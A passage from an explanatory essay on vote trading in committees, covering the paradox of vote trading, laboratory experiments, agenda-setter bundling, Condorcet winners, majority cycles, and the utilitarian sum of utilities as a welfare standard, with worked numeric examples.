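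Foresight would prevent the original series of swaps, since voters 2 and 3 would refuse the first one if they expected to end up with 0 instead of 2. But they could make both of their own swaps at once and get 5 each, and voter 1 could offer neither of them anything to change course. In a model Casella and Macé describe, voters consider only where a chain of trades will end. In some committees, no such chain leads to a stable allocation, so foresight can make it harder for trading to reach a stable outcome.

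### Trading in the laboratory

In *Vote trading*, McKelvey and Ordeshook (1980) report ninety bargaining experiments with groups of three or five people. In eighteen of them, participants could make binding commitments. Nine of these eighteen groups first traded to an inefficient outcome, and five of the nine later moved to an efficient one. Without binding commitments, they found little sign of the paradox. In one three-person game, for example, six of seven trials ended in what they call "equitable" outcomes.

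*Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes* (Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey, 2012) cites these experiments as showing that the paradox can occur in practice. This is fair for binding deals, which Riker and Brams assumed. The other trials suggest that groups may avoid the worst results when people can back out of a deal.

McKelvey and Ordeshook describe the procedure for their vote-trading games in a 1979 paper, *Some Experimental Ambiguities with Respect to the Core for Majority Rule Voting Games*. Each participant received a list of bills, usually five, with their own payoff from each. Instead of exchanging ballots, any majority could settle some or all of the bills by signing an agreement card, and these decisions were final.

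In one five-person game, bill A was worth 10 to player 1 and −2 to player 2, and bill B was worth −2 to player 1 and 10 to player 2. These two could gain 8 each by supporting each other's bill, but the other three players would lose 4, 4 and 10. A majority preferred passing only bills C and E to every other outcome, but just two of seven groups chose that outcome. When McKelvey and Ordeshook lowered player 1's value for bill B so that player 1 no longer gained from the deal, three of seven groups chose it.

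They then gave seven groups the preferences from the original game but made them choose one of 26 complete packages of decisions. All seven chose the package with only C and E. McKelvey and Ordeshook concluded that people had gone wrong by settling the bills a few at a time. But seven groups is a small sample, and in a different game with packages, groups chose the outcome that a majority preferred to all others only 60% of the time.

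Casella and Palfrey came closer to the theoretical model in *Trading Votes for Votes: An Experimental Study* (2017), published in 2021 as *Trading Votes for Votes: A Laboratory Study*. They put 85 students into committees of five, with two or three issues to decide, and showed everyone's values and votes on screen. A participant could offer a vote on one issue for a vote on another. When somebody accepted, whoever had made the offer saw what the results would be if voting took place immediately and could still reject the trade. Trading lasted two or three minutes, plus ten seconds after each trade, and the computer then cast all the votes according to their holders' preferences.

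Committees made between 2.25 and 3 trades per round on average. The final allocation of votes was stable, meaning no pair could both gain from another trade, in 76% of rounds with two issues and 64% of rounds with three. More than 80% of final allocations were at most one trade away from stability. Casella and Palfrey's theory also predicted which voters would end up with more or fewer votes on an issue than they started with, and the averages moved in the predicted direction in all 29 cases.

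The stability figures are less impressive because a committee can become stable by accident. A pointless trade may widen a majority beyond one vote, leaving nobody with a pivotal vote to trade on that issue. In the two-issue committees, a single random trade from an unstable allocation had at least a 30% chance of producing a stable one. Still, the students ended up closer to stability than simulated committees that traded at random.

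The experiment gives less support to the idea that people trade only when both sides gain immediately. Both traders gained immediately in 17% to 26% of trades, far more than the 1% to 3% in the random simulations, but more than 40% of trades changed neither trader's payoff.

In the two sets of committees with three issues, 12% and 14% of trades led to losses by the end of the round, compared with the traders' position when they made the deal. Only 4% and 6% left both traders better off. This resembles the paradox, in which later trades wipe out the gains from earlier ones. But Casella and Palfrey measured these losses from the moment of the trade, so the losses don't show that whole committees ended up worse off than they would have without trading. The most common final outcome in every version of the experiment was the one the committee would have reached with no trades.

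### An agenda setter who splits and combines bills

Voters can end up in the same position without trading if someone else decides what goes into each bill. *Slicing and Bundling* (Câmara and Eguia, 2017) gives an example with three voters and three policies (education, gun control and taxes). Each policy is worth 3 to one voter and −2 to each of the other two. An agenda setter, who has no vote, wants all three to pass.

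If the committee votes on the policies separately, each fails by 2 to 1. If the agenda setter puts all three in one bill, every voter would get 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, so everyone rejects it. A bill containing just two of the policies passes, but that leaves the third with nothing to combine it with. The agenda setter can do better by splitting each policy in half and proposing three bills:

| Bill | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
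|---|---|---|---|
| Half of education, half of gun control | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Half of education, half of taxes | 0.5 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Half of gun control, half of taxes | −2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Each bill passes 2 to 1. Together, the three bills enact the same package that the voters would have rejected unanimously as a single bill. As in Riker and Brams's example, each voter gains from the two bills they vote for, but loses more than they gained when the other two voters pass the third.

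Câmara and Eguia assume that the voters know one another's preferences and think ahead. But the result on one bill doesn't change what anyone stands to gain from another, so on the last bill each voter votes for whatever is better for them. Since earlier votes cannot change that, the same reasoning applies to every bill before it. The voters would all like to agree to reject every bill, but on each bill two of them would gain by breaking the agreement.

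An agenda setter can also pass projects that no trade between voters would produce. Casella and Macé imagine one who takes a bundle of projects that a majority wants and adds a project that every voter slightly dislikes. The bundle still passes if the dislike is small enough.

Câmara and Eguia prove that, under simple majority rule, the agenda setter's best set of bills leaves at least half the voters, and in an odd-sized committee a majority, no better off than if nothing had passed. The main conditions are that the whole programme would fail as a single bill but some bill could pass. If enough voters to pass a bill were better off overall, the agenda setter could add more of the unpopular policies and still get the bills through. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies an agenda setter who makes one proposal after another, adapting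 each to what has already passed. In a broad class of settings, she gets her favourite outcome even though the voters are sophisticated and she cannot commit to her later proposals.

Câmara and Eguia consider two remedies: requiring unanimity and allowing only one bill. They prove that no voter is worse off under either remedy if all voters rank the policies, and the option of passing nothing, in the same order.

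The three voters in the example do not share a ranking, but unanimity still protects them. The three payoffs from any bill add up to less than zero, so at least one voter will always object. A limit of one bill protects them less well. The agenda setter could combine all of education, all of gun control and half of taxes. Voters 1 and 2 would break even and, in Câmara and Eguia's model, voters who break even vote in favour. Voter 3 would get −2.5, which is worse than the −1 each voter gets from the three separate bills.

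## What the majority would choose: the Condorcet winner

Many people would judge a committee's decisions by whether most of its members wanted them. With several issues, this means comparing packages, each of which specifies which issues pass and which fail. One package beats another if a majority prefers it. A Condorcet winner is a package that beats every other package head-to-head. If there is one, it has a good claim to be the will of the majority. But there may not be one, because majority preferences can form a cycle, so that every package loses to some other.

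The economist Kenneth Arrow drew attention to these cycles in 1951, and Buchanan and Tullock wrote *The Calculus of Consent* partly in response. They thought Arrow's problem looked different once voters had many decisions to make. In their chapter on majority voting, hosted by Econlib, they argue that we can analyse a voting rule only by looking at its results over a series of issues. Tullock went further in an appendix he wrote alone, where, as Casella and Macé explain, he claimed that trading would reach the Condorcet winner if there was one. Otherwise, trading would prevent cycles, and "the problem of the cyclical majority vanishes". The sociologist James Coleman supported this view in 1966, and Casella and Palfrey found it still repeated in Wikipedia's article on logrolling in 2018.

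### Park's result

In 1967 the economist R. E. Park published a short reply to Coleman. His main result concerns separable preferences, and the proof takes four steps:

1. Take any package that decides at least one issue against the majority on that issue.
2. Reverse the decision on that issue and leave the rest of the package alone.
3. Because preferences are separable, each voter can compare the two packages by looking only at the issue that changed. The majority on that issue therefore prefers the new package.
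4. So the original package loses to at least one other and cannot be a Condorcet winner.

This argument rules out every package except the one that decides each issue the way most voters want on that issue. Voting without trades produces that package, so if there is a Condorcet winner, it must be the no-trade outcome.

The third step fails if preferences are not separable. For example, a voter may want a new bridge only if the committee also funds the road to it. Whether reversing the decision on the bridge helps this voter then depends on whether the committee funds the road.

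By the Condorcet standard, trading can at best return the group to the outcome it started with, because a Condorcet winner, if there is one, is already the outcome before anyone trades, and trading cannot create one if there is none. Jones credits Park with quickly refuting the idea that trading removes majority cycles, though Riker and Brams note that Coleman thought Park's assumptions were unrealistically restrictive.

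In the five-voter example from the first section, "both pass" is the Condorcet winner. It beats "neither passes" by 3 to 2, and it also beats each package in which only one issue passes. The committee leaves this package with the first swap and returns to it with the second.

### The cycle in the two-issue example

The two-issue example has no Condorcet winner. Three comparisons form a cycle:

| Comparison | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Majority prefers |
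|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass or only X passes | 2a or a | −2 or 2 | −2 or −4 | Both pass |
| Only X passes or neither passes | a or 0 | 2 or 0 | −4 or 0 | Only X passes |
| Neither passes or both pass | 0 or 2a | 0 or −2 | 0 or −2 | Neither passes |

Each majority is 2 to 1, and the results are the same for any positive a. "Only Y passes" also loses to "both pass", so each of the four packages loses to at least one other.

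When voters 2 and 3 swap votes, they move the committee from "both pass" to "neither passes". A majority prefers the new outcome, which could be an argument for trading, but a majority would also prefer to move from there to "only X passes", and then back to "both pass".

The paradox of vote trading is also a cycle of this kind. In Riker and Brams's six-issue table, each swap has the support of two of the three voters, yet all three prefer the starting outcome to the final one.

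### Why trades and cycles go together

Several authors noticed this connection in the early 1970s. According to Koehler, Bernholz (1973) showed in *Logrolling, arrow paradox and cyclical majorities* that vote trading implies a majority cycle. Koehler set out to prove that vote trading and a majority cycle require exactly the same preferences.

If the voters who gain from trading form a majority, the equivalence follows quickly from Park's result. Suppose a majority prefers some other package to the no-trade outcome. Then the no-trade outcome is not a Condorcet winner, and by Park's result no other package can be one. Leaving ties aside, every package must lose to another. Since there are finitely many packages, moving repeatedly from a package to one that beats it must eventually lead back to an earlier package, which completes a cycle. Conversely, if there is no Condorcet winner, some package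 beats the no-trade outcome, and the majority that prefers this package has enough votes to make all its members better off than they would be without trading.

Koehler also mentions a similar result about elections by Joe Oppenheimer, that a coalition of minorities can win if and only if there is an underlying cycle. In the two-issue example, a party that promised to defeat both issues would win the votes of voters 2 and 3, who are each in the minority on the issue they care about most, against a party that promised to pass both. But a party that promised to pass only X could then beat the winner.

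The equivalence does not hold when the traders are a minority. In the five-voter example, the committee has a Condorcet winner, but voters 3 and 4 still benefit from their swap because two people are enough to overturn two close votes, even if the other three object.

### Promises and ballots

Park also argued that only the Condorcet winner could be stable, because a majority would overturn any other outcome. Casella and Macé object that this depends on when trades happen and whether they are binding, which Park did not specify.

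Suppose that voters 2 and 3 in the two-issue example have only promised to vote against X and Y. Voter 1 can then offer to vote against Y if voter 2 breaks the promise and votes for X. Both prefer "only X passes" to "neither passes", so they agree. Next, voters 1 and 3 can agree to vote for Y, which brings the committee back to "both pass", and the bargaining can start again. Koehler was making the logical point that exchanges of votes lead to instability, though he did not expect real legislatures to cycle frantically like this.

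If voters 2 and 3 have instead exchanged ballots, voter 3 holds two of the three votes on X. Voters 1 and 2 are a majority of the committee and still prefer "only X passes", but they have just one vote on X between them. Trading therefore stops at "neither passes", even though the voters' preferences still form a cycle.

The theorem that some sequence of trades always reaches a stable allocation therefore only partly supports Tullock. It shows that trading can settle on a decision, but not that a majority would prefer that decision to the alternatives. According to Casella and Macé, Ferejohn had already argued in 1974 that stability and the Condorcet winner had no logical connection. He blamed the field's conflicting conclusions on a lack of agreement about concepts and definitions. Casella and Macé add that the early papers often leave unclear whether voters avoid a trade because they expect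 others to undo it, or make the trade and then see it undone.

### When trading ends away from the Condorcet winner

Casella and Palfrey prove that binding trades can leave a committee stuck at an outcome other than its Condorcet winner. Their example has five voters and three issues:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue A | 4 | −7 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
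| Issue B | 1 | 1 | −4 | 4 | −1 |
| Issue C | −3 | 4 | 2 | −2 | 2 |

Without trading, all three issues pass by 3 to 2, and this package beats each of the other seven. But three swaps lead away from it:

| | Issues that pass | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | A, B, C | 2 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 5 |
| After 2 and 3 swap on A and B | C | −3 | 4 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
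| After 4 and 5 swap on A and B | A, B, C | 2 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 5 |
| After 1 and 3 swap on B and C | A | 4 | −7 | 1 | −1 | 4 |

The second swap restores the Condorcet winner, but the votes are now distributed differently, and the third swap permanently replaces that outcome. Voter 3 ends up with three of the five votes on B and cares more about defeating B than about winning both A and C. No group can make another trade that benefits all its members. Voters 2, 4 and 5 would prefer the original package but no longer have the votes to restore it. Voter 2, who took part in the first swap, has seen their utility fall from −2 to −7.

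This cannot happen with only three voters. Any two of them form a majority, so if the no-trade outcome is a Condorcet winner, no pair can improve on it.

With two issues, any vote trading ends at the Condorcet winner if there is one. Voters who want to reverse only one result already cast all their votes on that issue the way they want, so trading among themselves won't change it. Every useful trade must therefore reverse both results, and the committee can only move between the no-trade outcome and its opposite. Each voter prefers one of these two outcomes, which divides the committee into two camps. Voters trade only within their own camp, so the larger camp always keeps a majority of the votes on both issues and can overturn the outcome it dislikes.

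Trading on two issues works like a majority vote between the no-trade outcome and its opposite. If the committee ends up at the opposite outcome, a majority prefers it to the no-trade outcome. But the opposite outcome is not a Condorcet winner, since it still loses to packages in which only one issue passes.

With more voters and issues, trading may or may not end at the Condorcet winner. Casella and Macé say nobody knows whether, in this model, there is always at least one sequence of trades that ends at the Condorcet winner when one exists.

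### Voters who look ahead

Voters might do better if they thought about what their trades would lead to. In the five-voter, two-issue example, voters 3 and 4 would have no reason to swap if they expected voters 1 and 2 to undo the effect.

In Casella and Palfrey's model of farsighted trading, everyone who trades must strictly prefer the outcome at the end of the whole chain of trades to the one in place when they trade. They may accept a loss along the way. The process is stable once no further such chain is possible.

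Farsighted vote trading never produces the Condorcet winner. Park showed that only the no-trade outcome can be the Condorcet winner, and the voters who make the first trade must strictly prefer the final outcome to the no-trade outcome, so the two outcomes must differ.

Foresight can even make voters leave a Condorcet winner that short-sighted traders would have kept. One of Casella and Palfrey's examples has these values:

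| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue A | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Issue B | −2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 |

Both issues pass without trading, and this package is the Condorcet winner. Voter 4 gets 1 from it and voter 5 gets −3. Voter 4 then gives voter 5 a vote on B in exchange for a vote on A, so only A passes and voter 4 drops to −1. A short-sighted voter would never agree to this trade, but after it voters 3, 4 and 5 would all prefer that only B pass. Voters 3 and 5 give all their votes to voter 4, who then controls both issues and passes only B. Voter 4 finishes with 2 and voter 5 with −1, so both are better off than at the start, but the other three voters are worse off.

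Casella and Macé think people are unlikely to have this much foresight in real life, and they report that the laboratory data clearly contradict it. They also stress that the conclusions depend on this definition of foresight, so other ways of modelling it might give different results.

### What majority preference leaves out

The Condorcet standard needs only each voter's ranking of the packages, so it avoids comparing utilities across voters. Casella and Palfrey give this as their reason for not using sums of utilities, which can change even when every voter's ranking stays the same. Unlike a Pareto improvement, a majority's choice can make some people worse off, so the standard can rank outcomes that the Pareto tests leave unranked.

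But Casella and Palfrey also note that a Condorcet winner typically does not exist. Without one, the standard cannot approve even a bargain that benefits everyone. In the earlier example with three projects, each worth 3 to one voter and −1 to the others, everyone prefers passing all three projects to passing none. But two voters would rather pass only their own two projects. A majority prefers passing just one of those two to passing both, and a majority prefers passing none to passing one. These preferences form a cycle that includes both passing all three and passing none, so neither is a Condorcet winner.

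The standard also ignores most information about the intensity of voters' preferences. Intensities affect how each voter ranks the packages, but when voters disagree about two packages, only the number of voters on each side matters. In the two-issue example, voter 1 has one vote in each comparison, however large a is.

Permanent minorities fare worst. Suppose 60 members of a club disagree with the other 41 on every issue. Deciding everything the way the 60 want beats every other package by 60 to 41, so it is the Condorcet winner. This would still be true if the 41 cared desperately about one issue and the 60 barely cared about it. The 41 would gladly give up all their other votes to win that issue, but the 60 have no use for those votes because they already win everything.

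## The sum of utilities and how it judges a trade

A standard that takes account of how much voters care has to combine their gains and losses somehow, and the simplest way is to add them up. If u<sub>i</sub>(x) is voter i's utility from outcome x, the group's welfare is

W(x) = u<sub>1</sub>(x) + u<sub>2</sub>(x) + … + u<sub>N</sub>(x).

The sum gives every voter the same weight and depends only on the final results, not on who held which ballots or who bargained with whom. Adding utilities assumes that they share a unit, so that a gain of 2 to one voter outweighs a loss of 1 to another. Economists call the sum utilitarian welfare. Casella and Macé also use "utilitarian efficiency" to mean the highest possible sum, a much stronger requirement than Pareto efficiency.

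### One issue at a time

In the standard model, a voter's utility is the total of z(i,k) over the issues that pass. We can therefore add in a different order, first across the voters on each issue and then across the issues. Let

S(k) = z(1,k) + z(2,k) + … + z(N,k).

S(k) is the total intensity of issue k's supporters minus the total intensity of its opponents. W(x) is the sum of S(k) over the issues that pass in outcome x.

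If an issue was going to pass and now fails, the group loses S(k), so welfare changes by the opponents' total minus the supporters' total. If an issue was going to fail and now passes, welfare changes by the supporters' total minus the opponents'. The same formula covers both cases:

change in the sum = total intensity of the side that was losing − total intensity of the side that was winning.

Casella and Macé discuss a committee with a single proposal, which is worth 12 to Ann, 10 to Alex and −30 to Bob. It passes by 2 votes to 1, but the sum of utilities would be 30 − 22 = 8 higher if it were defeated, as Bob wants.

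With several issues, the effect of a trade is the total of these changes over the issues it reverses. The sum of utilities is highest when every issue with a positive S(k) passes and every issue with a negative S(k) fails. Riker and Brams's six-issue table has 64 possible outcomes, but calculating S(k) for each issue is enough to find the best one. This shortcut requires separable preferences, because otherwise an issue's effect on the sum depends on how the other issues are decided.

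Judging the issues separately can show that a trade combines a good reversal with a bad one. Suppose that voter 1 in the two-issue example values X at 3 and Y at only 0.5, while voters 2 and 3 have their usual values. Defeating X changes the sum by 4 − (3 + 2) = −1, and defeating Y changes it by 4 − (0.5 + 2) = 1.5. The swap between voters 2 and 3 defeats both, for a net gain of 0.5. The group would gain 1.5 if Y alone failed, but voter 3 will not give up Y without getting something on X.

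### How intense the minority has to be

Suppose that M voters are on the winning side of an issue and m are on the losing side. Each side's total intensity is its average intensity times its number of members, so reversing the result raises the sum if

m × (minority's average intensity) > M × (majority's average intensity).

Dividing both sides by m and by the majority's average shows that the average minority voter must care more than M/m times as much as the average majority voter.

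| Vote before the reversal | Minority's average must exceed the majority's by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 2 |
| 3 to 2 | 1.5 |
| 4 to 1 | 4 |
| 6 to 5 | 1.2 |
| 51 to 50 | 1.02 |
| 60 to 41 | 1.46 |

A one-for-one swap between fully informed voters can reverse only results decided by one vote. Reversing such a result raises the sum of utilities if the minority's average intensity of preference is more than (N + 1)/(N − 1) times the majority's, where N is the number of voters. In a committee of 101, the minority has to care only 2% more on average. The swap does not have to meet this condition on both issues, since a large gain on one can make up for a loss on the other.

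When the two sides care equally on average, the larger side has more total utility at stake, so the majority's decision maximises the sum. Charroin and Vanberg (2024), in *Logrolling affects the relative performance of alternative q-majority rules*, compare rules that differ in how many votes a proposal needs. They start from the related result that simple majority gives the highest total or expected payoff if members vote sincerely and their payoffs are symmetric in expectation. They argue that logrolling systematically changes this conclusion, and in some of their simulations unanimity does better than majority rule.

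The low threshold in a large committee may seem to make trading look attractive, but the traders themselves contribute little to the totals. We can see this by splitting the effect of a swap into two parts. Each trader gains the difference between their intensity on the issue they win and their intensity on the issue they give up. On each issue, (N − 1)/2 bystanders lose and (N − 3)/2 gain. If every bystander has the same intensity *c* on both issues, their gains and losses cancel except for one loss of *c* per issue, and

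change in the sum = the two traders' combined gain − 2*c*.

This formula is the same for 3 voters as for 101, but in a committee of 101, a small difference in average intensity between the losing and gaining bystanders can outweigh the traders' gains. Suppose that two traders each gain 2 from a trade, and that on each issue the 50 losing bystanders have an average intensity of 1.1 and the 49 gaining bystanders an average of 1. The bystanders then lose 55 − 49 = 6 on each issue, or 12 altogether. If the losing bystanders' average is 0.9 instead, the traders would make the same deal, but the bystanders would gain 4 on each issue, or 8 altogether.

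Trading can also fail to achieve large gains in the sum. Suppose that in the club where 60 members outvote the other 41 on everything, each of the 41 has an intensity of 10 on one issue and each of the 60 has an intensity of 1. Reversing the result on that issue would raise the sum by 410 − 60 = 350. But the 41 still have no votes that the 60 need, so no trade will reverse it.

### Identical rankings, opposite answers

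In the two-issue example, voters 1 and 2 support X with intensities *a* and 2, and voter 3 opposes it with intensity 4. Defeating X therefore changes the sum by 4 − (a + 2) = 2 − a. Y has the same total intensity on each side, so defeating it also adds 2 − a. The whole trade changes the sum by

(2 − a) + (2 − a) = 4 − 2a.

Voters 2 and 3 together gain 4, and voter 1 loses 2a. The sum therefore falls by 2 when a = 3 and rises by 2 when a = 1. It is unchanged when a = 2. In that case, the opponent of X has an intensity of 4, twice the supporters' average of 2.

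| Outcome | Sum, any a | a = 3 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y both pass | 2a − 4 | 2 | −2 |
| Only X passes | a − 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Only Y passes | a − 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Neither passes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unlike majority preferences, the sums cannot form a cycle, because each outcome has a single total and totals can be put in order. For a = 3, "both pass" has a higher sum than "neither passes", although two of the three voters prefer "neither passes". For a = 1, the outcome those two voters prefer has the higher sum.

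No criterion that uses only the voters' rankings can match the sum in both versions. The rankings are the same in both, so the criterion must either approve the trade both times, which disagrees with the sum when a = 3, or reject it both times, which disagrees when a = 1. This applies to the Pareto tests, the Condorcet standard and any other criterion based on rankings, such as one that awards three points for a voter's first choice, two for the second and so on.

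Someone who doubts that voter 1's utility can be compared with anyone else's will instead conclude that the sum treats two identical situations differently.

The sum is also simpler to apply to a series of trades. In Riker and Brams's six-issue table, S(k) is 1 for every issue, so each of the three swaps lowers the sum by 2, from 6 to 4 to 2 to 0. If the 3s in the table are replaced with 1s, every S(k) is −1, and each swap raises the sum by 2, from −6 to −4 to −2 to 0.

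### What follows from a Pareto improvement

The sum and the Pareto tests have one firm connection. If moving from y to x is a Pareto improvement, then W(x) is greater than W(y). To prove this, write the difference as

W(x) − W(y) = [u<sub>1</sub>(x) − u<sub>1</sub>(y)] + … + [u<sub>N</sub>(x) − u<sub>N</sub>(y)].

If a trade makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, it raises the sum of utilities, because at least one voter's change in utility is positive and none is negative. This would still be true if we multiplied each voter's utility by a different positive number, so this particular conclusion doesn't depend on choosing the right units.

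A trade can raise the sum of utilities without being a Pareto improvement. In the two-issue example with a = 1, the trade raises the sum by 2, but voter 1 loses 2.

An outcome with the highest sum must be Pareto efficient, since any Pareto improvement on it would have a higher sum. But an efficient outcome need not have the highest sum. For a = 3, all four outcomes in the example are efficient, and their sums range from 0 to 2.

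The connection helps explain the earlier case of n projects, each worth H to one voter and −L to each of the others. Each project adds H − (n − 1)L to the sum. This amount is positive exactly when passing every project is a Pareto improvement on passing none, because the voters' positions are symmetrical. They share the total equally, so they all gain if it rises.

A bargain among a bare majority affects voters unequally. With 101 voters and H = 60L, suppose that 51 voters pass their own 51 projects. Each member of the majority gains 60L from one project and loses 50L on the other 50, for a net gain of 10L. Each of the 50 outsiders loses 51L. The sum changes by 510L − 2,550L = −2,040L, or −40L for each project. Doing nothing and passing the 51 projects are both Pareto efficient here, so the efficiency test does not rank one above the other, while the sum of utilities ranks the bargain below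 doing nothing.

With three voters, H = 3 and L = 1, each project adds 1 to the sum of utilities. If voters 1 and 2 make a deal without voter 3, the sum rises from 0 to 2, even though voter 3 ends up with −2. Including voter 3's project would raise the sum to 3. By this measure, the two-voter deal is better than no deal, but a deal that includes all three voters is better than both.

### Mueller's gains and Ferejohn's reply

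The early supporters of vote trading rarely said which of these standards they meant. Dennis Mueller, one of these supporters, published a comment in 1967 on Coleman's article about trading. Jones groups the comment with the work of Coleman and of Buchanan and Tullock, who thought trading could make decisions reflect how strongly voters feel and also remove majority cycles. Mueller also suggested treating trades as enforceable exchanges of ballots. Casella and Macé point out that Riker and Brams adopted this suggestion. Riker and Brams used it in the best-known counterexample to the optimistic view of trading.

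In *Constitutional Democracy and Social Welfare*, Mueller (1973) fitted his ideas into a larger theory that divides collective decisions between a constitutional stage and a parliamentary stage and draws implications for democratic reform. *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes* cites the article among those that presented freely traded votes as a possible remedy for majority rule's failure to reflect how strongly voters feel.

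Mueller, Philpotts and Vanek (1972), in *The social gains from exchanging votes*, tried to estimate those gains by simulation. *Earmarks*, an American Affairs essay that urges Congress to bring back spending provisions for individual districts, relies on their results. According to the essay, they found that logrolling nearly always takes a society very close to Pareto optimality, and that the expected gains were largest when the assembly was almost evenly divided and the two sides had very different interests.

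The essay gives no figures and does not say how Mueller and colleagues measured the gains, so the findings are hard to interpret. An outcome is either Pareto efficient or not, so the Pareto tests alone cannot measure how close an outcome is to being efficient or how large a gain is. Measuring either requires a further scale, such as the share of the highest possible sum that trading achieves. If the claim is only that trading usually ends at an efficient outcome, it may not mean much. When voters' preferences are unrelated, as in the earlier example with 11 voters, even a committee that decided by tossing coins would almost always reach an efficient outcome.

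The finding about evenly divided assemblies would make sense if the measure was a sum of utilities. When the sides are nearly equal, the factor M/m is close to 1, so a minority needs to care only slightly more than the majority for a reversal to raise the sum. In an assembly split 80 to 20, it would have to care more than four times as much. At most, this makes the finding plausible; it doesn't establish what the simulation measured.

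American Affairs also describes an ordinary swap between two voters and concludes that it makes everyone better off. The essay makes the same inference from "both traders gain" to "everyone gains" that undermined Buchanan and Tullock's argument. It calls the analogy between vote trading and ordinary markets almost perfect, but Casella and Macé call the analogy misleading because the value of a vote depends on how the other votes are distributed.

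Riker and Brams described the optimists' claim more carefully in 1973. They wrote that a recently popular school believed trading improved "the traders' welfare" in the direction of Pareto-optimal allocations. They accepted that the traders gain, but added that other voters may lose as a result. However, they too went beyond the Pareto standard without saying so. They judged that occasional trading is probably good for society. They could not have meant that it harms nobody, because their own argument was about harm to nontraders. They must have been weighing some people's gains against others' losses, but they did not say how.

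Ferejohn replied that Mueller's question could not be decided by any standard but Pareto's. If he was objecting to this kind of vagueness, the complaint is fair. If he meant that no other measure could ever settle the matter, it is hard to defend, because the question, as Jones quotes it, is whether vote trading *can* produce welfare gains, and one example is enough to answer that. The two-issue example with a = 1 is such a case if welfare means the sum of utilities. The answer is yes even by Pareto's standard, because three voters who trade in a ring can pass three projects that leave all of them better off.

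Mueller's critics were right about a different question, whether trading *always* helps. The version with a = 3 shows that it does not. As Jones says, it is equally easy to construct situations in which trading adds value for the group and situations in which it reduces value. If we use the sum of utilities as the measure, the formula 4 − 2a gives a definite answer for each committee, but whether trading helps in general depends on which values of *a* are common.

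### How the sum became a common measure

Jones gives three reasons for using the sum. First, the Pareto approach does not compare people's utilities, so it is poorly suited to measuring how good a group decision is. Second, the sum measures how much a passionate minority has at stake and compares it directly with the stake of the indifferent majority. Third, the sum allows each issue to be examined separately, which neither the Pareto nor the Condorcet approach does.

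The first two reasons are essentially the same, and they will not persuade anyone who thinks the comparisons have no meaning. They do show that the sum is useful for judging whether trading lets intensity count. If supporters of trading object that majority rule ignores how much people care, it is reasonable to test trading with a measure that takes this into account. The Pareto tests do not, since a trivial loss counts against a trade as much as a terrible one.

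The third reason is practical convenience. A researcher can calculate the effect of reversing one result without knowing anything about the other issues, and can then average over thousands of possible committees.

Economists also came to the sum through research on vote markets. Casella and Turban (2012) use it as a benchmark in *Democracy Undone* and note that majority rule may not maximise utilitarian welfare, because it ignores the intensity of voters' preferences. In their survey, Casella and Macé stress that the logic of exchanging votes for votes depends only on voters' rankings, but when they turn to votes bought for money, they switch to cardinal utilities and judge the results by the sum. In their model of a market, a voter's utility is the value of the result to that voter plus any money received, minus any money paid. Whatever one voter pays, another receives, so the payments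 cancel in the sum and leave only the values of the result.

Not everyone uses the sum of utilities. Casella and Palfrey (2018), for example, keep to Pareto efficiency and the Condorcet winner. Jones also acknowledges a more basic objection. Some people think majority rule ignores how strongly voters feel by design, and they consider this a merit.

Even a committee that accepts the sum of utilities as its standard can't just ask members how strongly they favor or oppose each issue and pass every issue with a positive total. As Jones points out, voters who expect their answers to affect the decision have a reason to exaggerate and describe every issue as extremely important. In the two-issue example with a = 1, voter 1 could save both issues by claiming to value them at 3. Trading avoids this problem because a voter has to give up one vote to get another. We can learn something from a trade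 about how the two traders rank the issues, but nothing about voter 1, who neither gives up nor receives a vote.

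## Arguments for adding up utilities

The best-known arguments that the sum of utilities is the right standard for a committee, and not just a convenient one, come from John Harsanyi, a Hungarian-born economist who later shared a Nobel prize for his work on game theory. He published them in the 1950s, when most welfare economists still accepted Robbins's ban on comparing utilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, describe him as "running against the tide".

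### A chooser who might be anyone

Harsanyi sketched his first argument in a two-page note, *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* (1953), and restated it at length in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977). Someone who prefers capitalism because it has made them a millionaire is expressing a personal preference. If they instead had to choose between capitalism and socialism with the same chance of ending up in any social position under either system, self-interest could not bias their choice. Harsanyi thinks that choice would count as a moral judgement.

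Applied to a committee of N voters, the argument has three premises:

1. One outcome is better for the group than another if a rational and sympathetic person would prefer it, given an equal chance of being each voter.
2. A rational person chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the utility of each possible result multiplied by its probability and then added up.
3. When a sympathetic person imagines being voter i, they value the outcomes as voter i does.

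The chooser has a 1/N chance of being each voter, so outcome x has an expected utility of

[u<sub>1</sub>(x) + … + u<sub>N</sub>(x)] / N = W(x)/N.

This is the voters' average utility. The committee's size is the same whatever it decides, so the average and the sum rank outcomes in the same order.

In the two-issue example, without the trade, a chooser has one chance in three of getting 2a and two chances in three of getting −2, for an expected utility of (2a − 4)/3. After the trade, everyone gets 0. The trade changes the chooser's expected utility by (4 − 2a)/3, which is −2/3 when a = 3 and +2/3 when a = 1.

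| Outcome | Average, a = 3 | Average, a = 1 | Lowest utility, either version |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y both pass | 2/3 | −2/3 | −2 |
| Only X passes | 1/3 | −1/3 | −4 |
| Only Y passes | 1/3 | −1/3 | −4 |
| Neither passes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

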